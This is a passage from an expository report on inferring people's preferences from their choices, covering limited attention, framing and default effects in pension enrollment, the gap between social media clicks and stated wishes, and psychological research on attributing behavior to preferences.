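| Lentil, onion | Lentil |
| Tomato, onion | Onion |

These orders violate the weak axiom, because the diner chooses tomato over onion from the full menu but onion over tomato when those are the only two soups. Taking lentil off the menu changes the order from tomato to onion, so the diner must have noticed lentil and must prefer tomato to lentil.

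The observer can't tell where onion ranks in the diner's preferences. The diner may like onion best, then tomato, then lentil, but overlook onion whenever lentil is on the menu. Or they may like tomato best and onion least, but overlook tomato when the menu has only tomato and onion. Both explanations fit all four orders, and so does one that ranks onion in the middle. Masatlioglu and colleagues count a preference as revealed only if it holds in every explanation that fits the choices.

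Their rule can correct a natural mistake. Suppose a shop keeps cereal in two aisles, and a customer only ever visits the first. Boxes of oats and muesli are too large to share an aisle, and oats get priority for the first, so the customer never sees or buys muesli when oats are in stock. When those are the only two cereals, the customer buys oats. A criterion that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed for judging welfare directly from choices implies that the customer is better off with oats.

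This customer likes muesli more than oats. When the first aisle holds oats and bran, they buy bran. When oats sell out, muesli replaces them, and the customer buys it. When bran sells out too, granola replaces it, and they buy granola. The first change shows that they prefer bran to oats, and the second shows that they prefer muesli to bran. If their preferences are transitive, they prefer muesli to oats.

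The rule has two limits. First, it works only when a person's choices are inconsistent. If removing an unchosen option never changes what they pick, they may have compared everything carefully or noticed only the thing they picked, and an observer can't tell which from their choices. Second, the assumption about attention can be wrong. If a jar that a shopper has overlooked is removed from a crowded shelf, the shopper may spot the jar behind it and change their choice, even though they never noticed the first jar.

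The assumption can also mislead when a menu carries information. Luce and Raiffa's diner orders chicken from a short menu, but steak from a longer one that adds frog's legs. Under the rule, the diner must have overlooked the chicken on the long menu or the steak on the short one. But they may have read both menus in full and drawn a conclusion about the chef from the frog's legs. Observers can test the attention model, though. It fails if the removals show that a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no fixed preference fits that pattern.

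Attention also matters when people act step by step. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who choose which objects to keep in mind and then plan as if nothing else were there. Each driver weighs the usefulness of attending to an object against the mental effort, and may also habitually ignore some kinds of object, such as ice. A driver who ignores ice will drive straight over it, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the driver doesn't mind the risk, or even likes ice.

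To test whether a preference could explain such behavior, the researchers fitted a standard model that assumes full attention to one simulated driver with a habit of ignoring ice. The model fitted poorly even when they let it add rewards for driving on ice and adjusted its noise and discounting. The simulated driver used two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted model mostly used the first and sometimes never reached its destination. The researchers chose this road layout to show that the standard model can fail, so we cannot infer from this example how often it does.

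Banerjee and colleagues also tried to infer the drivers' habits from their routes, using 1,000 simulated drivers who each made 125 trips. The method worked well for habits of ignoring ice or traffic cones, but less well for habits of ignoring parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty in this simulation that drivers usually attend to parked cars whatever their habits, so their routes provide little evidence of the habit. The method assumes the drivers' rewards are known, and the problem is harder for an observer who is unsure about both rewards and attention. The method has not yet been tested by Banerjee and colleagues on real people.

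### Tests that remove a constraint

An observer can test these explanations most directly by supplying whatever the person may lack. They can lay a board over the drill for someone with a sore knee, tell the person that the drill is off, or point out the room to step past it. If the person then walks straight, a lack of ability, information or attention probably caused the detour. If they still go around, a preference about drills becomes more likely.

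How strongly another detour suggests a preference depends on whether the help worked. Suppose people go around the drill 90% of the time if they want to avoid drills or wrongly think this one is running, but only 20% of the time if neither is true. The observer tells the person that the drill is off. If everyone would believe this, another detour favors the preference over the false belief by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If only half would believe it, people who started with the false belief still go around the drill 55% of the time, and the factor drops to 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6. The observer should therefore check whether the person believed them, for example by asking afterward whether the person thought the drill was running.

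People can also face more than one obstacle. Someone who has a sore knee and thinks the drill is running will keep going around it if the observer only lays down a board or only explains that the drill is off. An observer who tried each remedy separately would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the person cares about drills. Trying both together avoids this mistake.

The help should not change what the person wants. Laying down a board takes a moment, but months of physiotherapy might leave someone enjoying exercise they used to avoid. Reminders carry a similar risk, because pointing at the path past the drill can sound like a request to use it. It is safer to list all the routes in the same tone, and to do the same on the trip with the shirt. Taking an option away, as in the soup example, has the advantage that the observer doesn't have to say anything.

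If a test makes the shift disappear, the person may still have acted on a preference, but one the observer misidentified. Someone who walks straight once they know the drill is off wants to avoid cutting their feet and doesn't mind stepping over drills.

For temptation, the equivalent help is a chance to commit in advance, such as by ordering and paying for the cafe meal before setting out. A sophisticated diner who prefers the cafe should welcome the offer, since they would no longer need to take the long way around. A naive diner may refuse it because they expect to walk past the donuts without trouble, so a refusal does not rule out temptation.

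## Framing and context effects

In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company changed how new employees joined its pension plan. When employees had to sign up, about 49% joined. Once the company enrolled everyone who didn't opt out, about 86% were in the plan. The employer matched contributions on the same terms both times, so people had the same reasons to save. Yet an observer who inferred preferences directly from enrollment would conclude that about half of employees wanted the plan under the first rule and most wanted it under the second.

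### What counts as a frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, study frames such as the order of candidates on a ballot, an online store's default option, and a casino table on the front page of a vacation catalog. These frames are irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but can affect what people choose. Salant and Rubinstein write a choice problem as a pair $(A, f)$, where $A$ is the set of options and $f$ is the frame.

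In one of Salant and Rubinstein's models, a shopper goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one if none is. If the store reverses the list, the shopper may buy something else, even though their standards haven't changed. An observer who doesn't record the order sees only that the shopper makes different choices from the same set. Salant and Rubinstein prove that, without further assumptions, some set of frames could account for any such pattern, so attributing the pattern to an unidentified frame doesn't explain it.

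Some people may stick with a default because they never consider the alternative, as in Masatlioglu and colleagues' model of attention. Others may want the alternative, but not enough to fill in a form. The default then makes the alternative take more effort to choose, but it still counts as a frame as long as it doesn't affect which outcome the person would rather end up with.

### Preferences that no frame reverses

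One response to framing is to trust only the choices that frames do not affect. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) turn this into a rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. A person unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$ if they never pick $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the frame. If they pick $x$ in one frame and $y$ in another, the rule does not rank the two.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler that helps show what the rule leaves out. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it back for each amount. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, although both groups could go home with the same things. Suppose one person values the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and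 $7.12 as a seller. In both frames they take the mug over $3 and $8 over the mug, so the rule ranks those pairs. It doesn't rank the mug against $5, because they would take the money as a chooser but keep the mug as a seller.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. If a person picks an option from a menu in some frame, the rule also never ranks anything else on that menu above it. No other rule with this property can rank more pairs.

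The drawback is that the rule gives no ranking for people whose choices change with the frame. For example, it cannot rank joining the pension plan against not joining for an employee who joins only when the plan is the default. The observer also has to know what the same person would do in every frame, but most employees start a job once and face one default.

Bernheim and Rangel allow observers to exclude choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this is not evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Excluding such choices can let the rule rank more pairs of options. With mugs and pensions, though, it is often unclear which frame is misleading.

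Bernheim and Rangel treat choices as a guide to welfare, whatever produces them, and do not claim to have found people's preferences. An observer who wants to know what people prefer has to assume that someone who would choose the same thing in every frame actually prefers it.

### Learning about a group from two defaults

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), Goldin and Reck make this assumption and three others, which together let an observer learn about a group even if each member faces only one frame. Their running example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Under an opt-in policy, 40% of customers give permission, while under an opt-out policy, 65% allow the use by not objecting.

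*Frame separability* means that the frame does not affect what people prefer. It fails if people choose between hot chocolate and ice cream once in winter and once in summer, because the season affects which they prefer.

*Frame exogeneity* means that the frame people face is unrelated to how they would choose under either frame. Assigning people to frames at random guarantees this. Frame exogeneity fails if a company uses opt-in only in countries where customers are especially protective of their data.

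Under the *consistency principle*, a person who would choose the same option under both frames (a consistent chooser) prefers that option. The principle fails if a bias affects people under both frames. For example, someone who keeps putting off saving may stay out of a pension plan under either default, although they would rather be in it.

*Frame monotonicity* means the frame moves people in only one direction. If it holds, switching to opt-out may lead some customers to share their data, but it never leads anyone to stop. It fails if some customers distrust the company and do the opposite of whatever it sets as the default.

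If all four assumptions hold, the 40% who share under opt-in would also share under opt-out, and the 35% who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in. This is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Would share under opt-in | Would refuse under opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Would share under opt-out | 40% | 25% |
| Would refuse under opt-out | 0% | 35% |

So 75% of customers are consistent choosers, and 40/75 of them, or about 53%, prefer to share. In general, if a share $y_0$ of people choose an option when it is not the default and $y_1$ choose it when it is, the proportion of consistent choosers who prefer it is

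$$\frac{y_0}{y_0 + (1 - y_1)}$$

The other 25% of customers follow the default, so we cannot tell from their choices whether they prefer to share. Depending on how many of them do, between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer to share.

The calculation relies entirely on people who choose against the default. Under the four assumptions, a customer who shares under opt-in must prefer to share, but one who shares under opt-out may just have left the setting alone. If half of the customers who follow the default would rather share, then about 26% of those who would rather refuse still share under opt-out, so seeing someone share under opt-out favors a preference for sharing by a ratio of only 3.8 to 1.

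Framing effects reverse the usual inference from a change in behavior. If two situations differ only in their frame, a person reveals their preference by acting the same way in both, while a change in behavior shows that the frame affects them. For example, an observer learns little about how someone feels about drills if that person goes around one only when a strip of tape leads that way. But someone who walks straight over the drill with or without the tape probably doesn't mind stepping on it.

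### If some people defy the default

Monotonicity is hard to check when each person faces only one frame. Suppose 5% of customers do the opposite of the default. They share under opt-in and refuse under opt-out, so the calculation wrongly counts them as consistent choosers of both kinds. Excluding them leaves 35% of customers who consistently share and 30% who consistently refuse, so about 54% of consistent choosers prefer to share. Correcting for such customers always moves the estimate away from one half, so the original 53% is a lower limit even if monotonicity fails.

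People's choices support much weaker conclusions about the preferences of the whole population. Without the monotonicity assumption, the privacy figures are consistent with anywhere from 5% to 100% of customers preferring to share. Goldin and Reck show that most people may even prefer an option that only a minority chooses under both frames.

Suppose 60% of customers share their data under opt-in and 65% share it under opt-out. These figures don't establish that most customers prefer to share. The same figures would appear if 25% of customers always share, 35% defy the default and 40% follow it. If everyone the default affects would rather keep their data private, 75% of customers prefer privacy. Defiance on this scale is unlikely, but the choices alone do not rule it out. Monotonicity, the assumption that no one defies the default, does rule it out, because the proportion who prefer an option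 must then lie between the proportions who choose it under the two frames.

### What the pension data show

Goldin and Reck applied their method to records of 9,887 employees at the insurance company. Enrollment was 49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out, so 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers. Of those, 77.7% preferred to enroll. Employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics, which supports exogeneity. Enrollment was also higher under opt-out in every group by pay, age, sex and race. That fits monotonicity, although a group could still contain a few people who would choose against whichever default they were given.

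To estimate how many employees preferred to enroll overall, an observer has to assume something about the preferences of those who followed the default. The table shows the estimates under several assumptions.

| Assumption about employees who followed the default | How many of them preferred to enroll | How many of all employees did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They had the same preferences as consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
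| They were no more likely than consistent choosers to prefer enrolling | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| They had the same preferences as consistent choosers of similar pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They followed the default because too little was at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The data give a reason to doubt that consistent and inconsistent choosers had the same preferences. Employees who earned over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those who earned under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. Comparing employees with similar characteristics accounts for this pattern, but could still miss differences the company did not record.

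The last row comes from a model in which people override the default only if getting what they want is worth the trouble. In this model, those who followed the default didn't care much either way, so it makes sense that their preferences were more evenly split. Every estimate in the table still depends on the four basic assumptions.

Another method varies something that affects how easily a frame sways people but not what they prefer, such as time pressure or the complexity of a form. Goldin and Reck illustrate it with invented figures for the privacy case. Suppose the company simplifies its settings, and now 45% of customers share under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. The proportion who choose consistently rises from 75% to 95%, but the proportion who consistently choose to share rises only from 40% to 45%. So only a quarter of the customers who became consistent prefer to share. The new figures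 imply that between 45% and 50% of all customers prefer to share, whereas the original figures didn't show whether a majority did.

The consistency principle is the most doubtful assumption for young, low-paid employees. In all four groups of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most consistent choosers seemed to prefer not to enroll. They may have put off saving under both defaults, or they may have had a good reason not to enroll, because employees could keep the employer's contributions only if they stayed at the company for two years. Across groups, the share who preferred to enroll accounted for over 90% of the variation in how many people stayed two years. This supports the second explanation, though people who change jobs often may also be more likely to put off saving.

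### Telling a frame from a reason

Calling something a frame assumes a view about what people care about. Hunger is harder to classify than the season. Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. The workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, regardless of the time of day the snack would arrive. Unlike hunger at delivery, hunger a week earlier is not a reason to want a chocolate bar.

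Bernheim and Rangel suggest distinguishing outcomes from frames by imagining that someone else makes the choice for the person. Conditions that would still affect the person's experience, such as their hunger when the snack arrives, belong to the outcome, while those that come only from the act of choosing, such as the order of the menu, belong to the frame. This works for snacks, but some people care about the act of choosing. Sen's dinner guest, who won't take the last apple, might happily eat it if the host handed it over, so this test would treat the guest's manners as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may make the distinction differently, and say their rule can be used however it is made. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* disagrees with their approach and with Salant and Rubinstein's, arguing that frames matter for people's welfare.

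Choices alone do not show what counts as a frame, but observers can sometimes test whether something is only a frame by working out what each classification predicts and looking for evidence. Automatic enrollment, for example, set new employees' contributions at 3% of salary. They might have taken this default as advice from their employer, in which case it gave them information. If employees saw the default as advice, those who had joined under the old policy might also have moved their contributions toward 3%. Goldin and Reck point out that they did not.

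### Preferences built during the choice

Even if everyone agrees on what the frames are, people may have no stable preference across them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often chose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over a long shot at a bigger one, but put a higher price on the long shot. O'Donoghue and colleagues later reexamined this kind of gap and found mixed evidence for stable preferences.

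Slovic and others came to think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, and that the question affects the result. Setting a price for a gamble, for example, may draw attention to the size of the prize. People who had no prior ranking of the gambles would then give different answers to different questions without misreporting anything.

A person's choices can be consistent within one frame and still depend on that frame. Bernheim and Rangel discuss work by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which calling attention to an arbitrary number affected people's choices, which were nevertheless consistent with one another for any given number. Someone could therefore satisfy the axioms of revealed preference theory after seeing one number, and satisfy them again with different valuations after seeing another.

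Infante and colleagues criticize economists who treat framing effects as mistakes and try to recover the "purified" preferences that people would otherwise have acted on. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. Joe's purified preference is supposed to be whatever he would choose with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. So they imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but otherwise feels as Joe does.

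SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no formula for weighing health against pleasure. If his reasoning doesn't settle the question, he makes no error by taking whichever food catches his eye, as Joe does. He could force himself to rank the two, but his ranking might have to be arbitrary, and then there would be no reason to think that Joe had the same ranking all along.

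Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. For example, people sometimes pick an energy tariff that costs more than another for exactly the same product, and it is safe to assume they would rather pay less. There is no such obvious ranking between cake and fruit.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that structural rationality can make sense of purified preferences without supposing that each person has a perfect reasoner inside. This answers part of the criticism, but there may be several ways to make Joe's attitudes fit together, some ranking cake first and others fruit, so the observer still may not know which he prefers.

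Goldin and Reck's estimate for consistent choosers avoids the problem because it does not assume that anyone else has a preference. Even if the employees who followed the default had no view about the pension plan, 77.7% of the consistent choosers could still prefer to enroll. The objection applies to attempts to extend this estimate to the employees who followed the default, because if they had no preference, it makes no sense to ask whether 56% or 71% of them preferred to enroll.

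### Clicks and stated wishes

Social media users often click on different posts from the ones they say they want to see. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that algorithms trained to predict clicks can fail to learn preferences. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry orders more and larger bags, and the owner eats far more than they want to. More data on what the owner eats would improve the pantry's predictions without fixing this problem.

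Kleinberg and colleagues also discuss an audit by Agan and colleagues, which found that Facebook's main feed ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it did the same with Hindu users' Muslim friends. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for how interested users were in the posts, and users said they valued posts from both groups equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, did not show this pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, which makes automatic clicking a plausible cause. Recording how fast people click would not help, because response-time methods can make a habit look like a strong preference.

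Studies with social media users have found similar gaps. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed showing the newest posts first. Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility but may have shown people more views they already agreed with.

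In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults curated their own news feeds. These feeds overlapped less with an engagement-maximizing feed than randomly ordered feeds did. If people's stated wishes had been unrelated to engagement, the overlap should have been about the same as for the random feeds, so participants seem to have steered away from engaging posts. They may not have wanted those posts or may have been embarrassed to choose them.

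The way researchers ask also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred feeds based on interviews with them 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. Another group described what they wanted in a more structured way, without an interview. They preferred the resulting feeds 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time, a difference that was not significant. An interview may help people express wishes they already had or help create those wishes.

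*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a way to rank posts from people's own Twitter feeds by values that matter to them. In one experiment, 141 participants compared these feeds with Twitter's ranking and said which contained more content reflecting a given value. The experiment tested whether people could see the difference, but someone can recognize that a feed reflects their values and still prefer the other one.

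None of this shows that stated wishes are people's true preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, which already favors stated wishes. People may also ask for serious news because it sounds respectable. If we treat scrolling and answering a survey as two frames, someone who clicks on angry posts but asks for fewer of them is not a consistent chooser, and we could not use the Goldin and Reck method to determine whether that person prefers to see fewer angry posts.

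The order of a list is an easier case, because hardly anyone wants an item just because it is at the top. People tend to click on higher search results even when lower ones are better, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that correcting for this has improved search rankings. A click on a result far down the list is stronger evidence of a preference than a click on the top result, just as choosing against a default is stronger evidence than accepting it.

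Bernheim and Rangel argue that people cannot settle the conflict by saying which of their choices should count. Their answer is just another choice, usually made at a distance from the temptation, so it cannot show whether choices made at a distance should take priority. A designer could learn more by asking people both before they open the app and while they are scrolling. If they request fewer angry posts both times, there is better reason to think that they want fewer, but if they do so only beforehand, the conflict remains.

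## How people infer preferences from other people's choices

People judge what their friends and colleagues like every day, usually from a few choices. Psychologists have studied these judgments since at least the 1940s. They have found that people often weigh the alternatives a person turned down sensibly, but allow too little for pressures that would have led almost anyone to act the same way.

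### Consensus, distinctiveness and consistency

In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people explain a behavior by comparing it with what happened on other occasions. If John laughs at a comedian, an observer can ask about three things:

- *Consensus*: whether other people laugh at this comedian too.
- *Distinctiveness*: whether John laughs at this comedian but not at most others.
- *Consistency*: whether John has usually laughed at this comedian in the past.

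If John always laughs at a particular comedian but rarely at others, and most other people laugh at that comedian too, the comedian is probably funny. If he always laughs at that comedian and at nearly every other one, but hardly anyone else laughs at that comedian, John is probably easy to amuse.

High distinctiveness means that a person's behavior changes with the situation. John laughs at one comedian and not at another, just as the person with the can goes around a drill but walks over a shirt. Low consistency suggests that the change came from chance or a passing circumstance, while high consensus suggests that it came from something that affects everybody, such as a strip of tape on the floor or a detour that takes very little effort.

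A preference about drills that most people don't share should produce low consensus, high distinctiveness and high consistency. But a bad knee would produce the same pattern, because the person could always walk over a shirt and never over a drill, while most other people could walk over both. A lasting false belief that the drill is running would also produce this pattern. Kelley's comparisons therefore can't distinguish a preference from other explanations that are specific to one person and one kind of object.

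High consensus doesn't rule out a preference either. If everyone goes around the drill, they may all want to avoid cutting their feet. The detour is then weak evidence of how this person differs from other people, which is what many psychologists in this field wanted to explain.

### How much each comparison matters to people

In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested whether people use these comparisons. A questionnaire described 16 behaviors, such as Sue being afraid of a dog and Ralph tripping over Joan's feet while dancing. Sixty-four Yale students read each description along with information about consensus, distinctiveness and consistency, in all eight combinations of high and low. They then said what had probably caused the behavior: the person, the stimulus (whatever the person was reacting to), the circumstances, or some combination. Another 23 students read only the descriptions.

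| Consensus | Distinctiveness | Consistency | Cause | Chose it with this information | Chose it with no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | The person | 86% | 24% |
| High | High | High | The stimulus | 61% | 18% |
| Low | High | High | Person and stimulus together | about 35% | 23% |

A personal preference about drills would produce the pattern in the last row. In McArthur's example, Ralph always trips over Joan's feet, but he doesn't trip over other partners' feet and other people don't trip over hers. The explanation is that the two of them don't dance well together. Only about a third of the students gave this kind of answer when the information pointed to it, so people seem to find it easier to blame one side than the combination.

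McArthur also calculated how much of the variation in the students' answers each kind of information explained.

| Cause | Consensus | Distinctiveness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 6.3% | 21.7% | 15.8% |
| The stimulus | 5.2% | 12.1% | 5.9% |
| The circumstances | 0.3% | 7.6% | 41.4% |
| Person and stimulus together | 0.6% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| All causes | 2.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

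The zero for distinctiveness is misleading because two opposite effects canceled out. High distinctiveness made students more likely to choose the combined cause when consensus was low and less likely when consensus was high.

Consensus had the least influence overall. In McArthur's example, a journal editor wants an author to believe that a rejected manuscript was poor. The results suggest that the editor would persuade the author more by saying that they reject few other manuscripts than by saying that many other editors had rejected this one. But consensus may not always be weak. In the three items where the stimulus was another person, consensus and distinctiveness had equal effects on how often students attributed the behavior to the stimulus.

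Neglecting consensus seriously weakens inferences about preferences, because other people's behavior is often the best sign of a frame or a shared constraint. Someone who sees one new employee join the pension plan described earlier may conclude that the employee wanted to save, unless they know that nearly everyone joins by default.

The students with no information also tended to blame the person. In 92 answers about four ordinary events, including Sue's fear of the dog and Ralph's tripping, they named the person alone 35 times and the stimulus alone 3 times. McArthur saw this as a bias, reasoning that fearful people are surely no more common than frightening dogs. That guess is reasonable, but nobody could check which answers were wrong because the events were invented and had no true cause.

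### What the chosen option had that the others lacked

Kelley's comparisons need several occasions or several people. In 1965, Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed correspondent inference theory, which describes how an observer can learn from a single choice. The observer looks for features that the chosen option has and the rejected options lack, because shared features can't explain why the person preferred one option to another.

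Jern and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. If the other boxes have different sandwiches but also have cookies, her choice suggests that she wanted the eggplant. If hers is the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the eggplant to get it. Similarly, a detour around the drill is weaker evidence about drills if the longer route also passes the coffee machine.

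Darren Newtson tested two versions of the principle in 1974. A choice should be stronger evidence that the person wanted a particular feature if the chosen option has few other unique features, or if the person gave up many features to get it. Participants judged people who were choosing how to spend a Friday evening. One option was babysitting for a professor, which someone might choose to win the professor's favor or just to get some studying done. The principle worked when its two versions agreed, but it gave no way to decide between them when they conflicted.

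### Inverting a model of choice

Jern and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from how people choose. Their model, which they call inverse decision-making, is the reversed logit rule described earlier, with the utilities of an option's features added up to give the utility of the option. If $u$ is a list of the utilities a person might have, and $c$ is their choice, then Bayes's rule gives

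$$P(u \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(c)}$$

Here $P(u)$ is the observer's starting probability for those utilities, and $P(c)$ is how probable the choice is on average across all the utilities the person might have. A choice that almost everyone would make has a high $P(c)$, so the observer learns little from it about the person's preferences.

The candy example shows how much this matters. In one illustration, Jern and colleagues suppose that each candy is worth 1 unit of utility with probability 0.6 or 2 units with probability 0.4. The table applies these values to three choices that each include candy X.

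| The person takes | and turns down | Probability if X is worth 1 | Probability if X is worth 2 | Probability afterward that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | one bag of A, B, C and D | 1.5% | 3.9% | 63% |
| X | A, B, C and D in four separate bags | 14% | 30% | 59% |
| X, A, B and C in one bag | D | 97% | 99% | 40.5% |

Giving up four candies for one is unlikely whatever X is worth, but it is 2.6 times as likely if X is worth 2. Taking X over four single candies is almost as informative, because the person could have taken any one of the others instead. But the last choice barely moves the probability from its initial 40%.

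### Three experiments

In their first experiment, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing one choice. About half the students read that the options were bags of candy, and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X. The model put the cards in almost the same order as the average student, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The other students read that the options were sets of electric shocks, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. For this group, the correlation was 0.90.

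These results also help rule out two simpler explanations of how the students ranked the candy cards. A pseudo-diagnostic observer would consider only how likely a choice would be if the person liked X best, and this rule put the cards in roughly the opposite order from the students (a correlation of −0.51). It fails, for instance, when only one bag is on offer, because the person is certain to take that bag whether or not they like X. Ranking choices by how surprising they were matched the students better (a correlation of 0.74) but still made large errors. For example, picking one of four bags that all contain X is fairly surprising, but it is no evidence that the person likes X.

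Jern and colleagues tested whether the students were just following simple rules about the number of candies and bags. They listed ten features of the choices that might matter, fitted weights to them using some of the cards, and then predicted the rankings of the cards they had held back. The average correlation was 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks. On the same cards, their own model scored 0.98 and 0.90 without any fitting.

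The evidence against simple rules is strong for candies but weak for shocks. A version of the feature model that guarded better against overfitting reached 0.88 for shocks, nearly as good as inverse decision-making. When Jern and colleagues looked at students individually, a single feature did better than inverse decision-making for 21 of the 39 students in the shock condition. Different students seemed to rely on different features, so no single rule explained the whole group.

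The second experiment returned to Newtson's unresolved conflict. Its 160 online participants each compared two people's choices of candy, with eight different comparisons in total. In one, Lee chose a bag containing X and A over two other bags of two candies, while Rachel chose X alone over two single candies. Lee gave up more candy, but may have chosen the bag for A. On average, participants judged that Rachel liked X more than Lee did, as the model predicted. If each candy has a utility of 1 or 2, the probability that X has a utility of 2 is 0.56 for Rachel and 0.54 for Lee. The model predicted the direction of all eight judgments correctly, but the experiment was too small to test whether it also predicts the sizes of the differences.

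The third experiment tested whether observers expect people always to choose what they like best. Observers who expected this would learn nothing from seeing someone repeat a choice. The 30 participants compared eight more pairs of choices. In each pair, both choices would be equally strong evidence of a preference for X if people always chose what they liked best. In every pair, participants favored the choice that was stronger evidence under the logit rule, even when the only difference was that one person had chosen X more often. People therefore seem to allow for some noise in others' choices and to treat repetition as a way to reduce it.

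The cards listed every option, and participants knew that nothing else about the options mattered, so the task was easier than inferring preferences in ordinary life. The model also has known errors. For example, it infers a stronger preference for driving when a commuter drives instead of taking a red bus or a blue bus than when there is only one bus. Jern and colleagues point out that other models of choice can handle this case.

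### Children

Young children can also consider what else a person could have chosen when inferring what that person likes. In *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of other people* (2010), Kushnir, Xu and Wellman had preschoolers and 20-month-olds watch someone take five toys of one kind from a box. The children inferred that the person liked that kind of toy if it was scarce in the box, but not if the box held nothing else, even though the person took five toys in both cases.

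This is good reasoning. If a fifth of the toys in a large box are ducks, someone who takes five toys at random will get five ducks about once in 3,000 tries, so taking five ducks suggests that the person was picking them out. If the box contains only ducks, anyone who takes five toys will get five ducks, so the result isn't evidence of what the person wants.

In *The child as econometrician* (2014), Lucas and colleagues later compared children's judgments with a formal model that, according to Jern and colleagues, is essentially the same as their own. Lucas and colleagues tested the model's predictions for 11 observed choices. Together with the studies of effort described earlier, these findings make it unlikely that adults learn to reason this way only through formal education. But children who make such inferences early can still make them badly when the pressures on a person are harder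 to see than the contents of a box.

### Underrating the situation

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, studied a case where those pressures were strong. Their participants, students at Duke University, read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated what its author really thought. Some learned that the author had chosen a side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. In this report's terms, the assignment is a constraint. If every student would write whatever the instructor asked for, an admirer and an opponent of Castro would be equally likely to write an assigned essay, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

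Participants estimated writers' attitudes toward Castro on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly for). When the writers had chosen their own side, the estimates were 59.6 for those who defended Castro and 17.4 for those who attacked him. When the instructor had assigned the sides, the estimates were 44.1 and 22.9, so assignment halved the gap.

Jones and Harris suspected that some participants hadn't understood that the position was assigned, so they repeated the study with debate speeches, in which people often defend views they don't hold. They then tried tape-recorded speeches about racial segregation, where the speaker came from either the North or the South. The table shows the difference between the attitudes participants attributed to speakers on opposite sides. The segregation scale was longer, from 15 to 105.

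| Topic | Gap when the speaker chose a side | Gap when someone else assigned it |
|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam essay | 42 | 21 |
| Castro, debate speech | 35 | 18 |
| Segregation, Northern speaker | 52 | 30 |
| Segregation, Southern speaker | 52 | 25 |

About half the gap remained each time. Participants in the debate study knew the speakers had little freedom. Those who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the speaker's freedom of choice at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Having participants write an assigned speech themselves beforehand didn't eliminate the gap either.

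Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error. *Possible Explanations*, a Carleton College psychology course page, notes that researchers have replicated it for over 30 years with the Jones and Harris design and on other topics, though mostly with American students. It also cites a 1998 study in which Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found the bias among Korean students. Unlike the Americans, the Koreans made more allowance for the assignment after they had faced one themselves.

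### Mistake or reasonable inference

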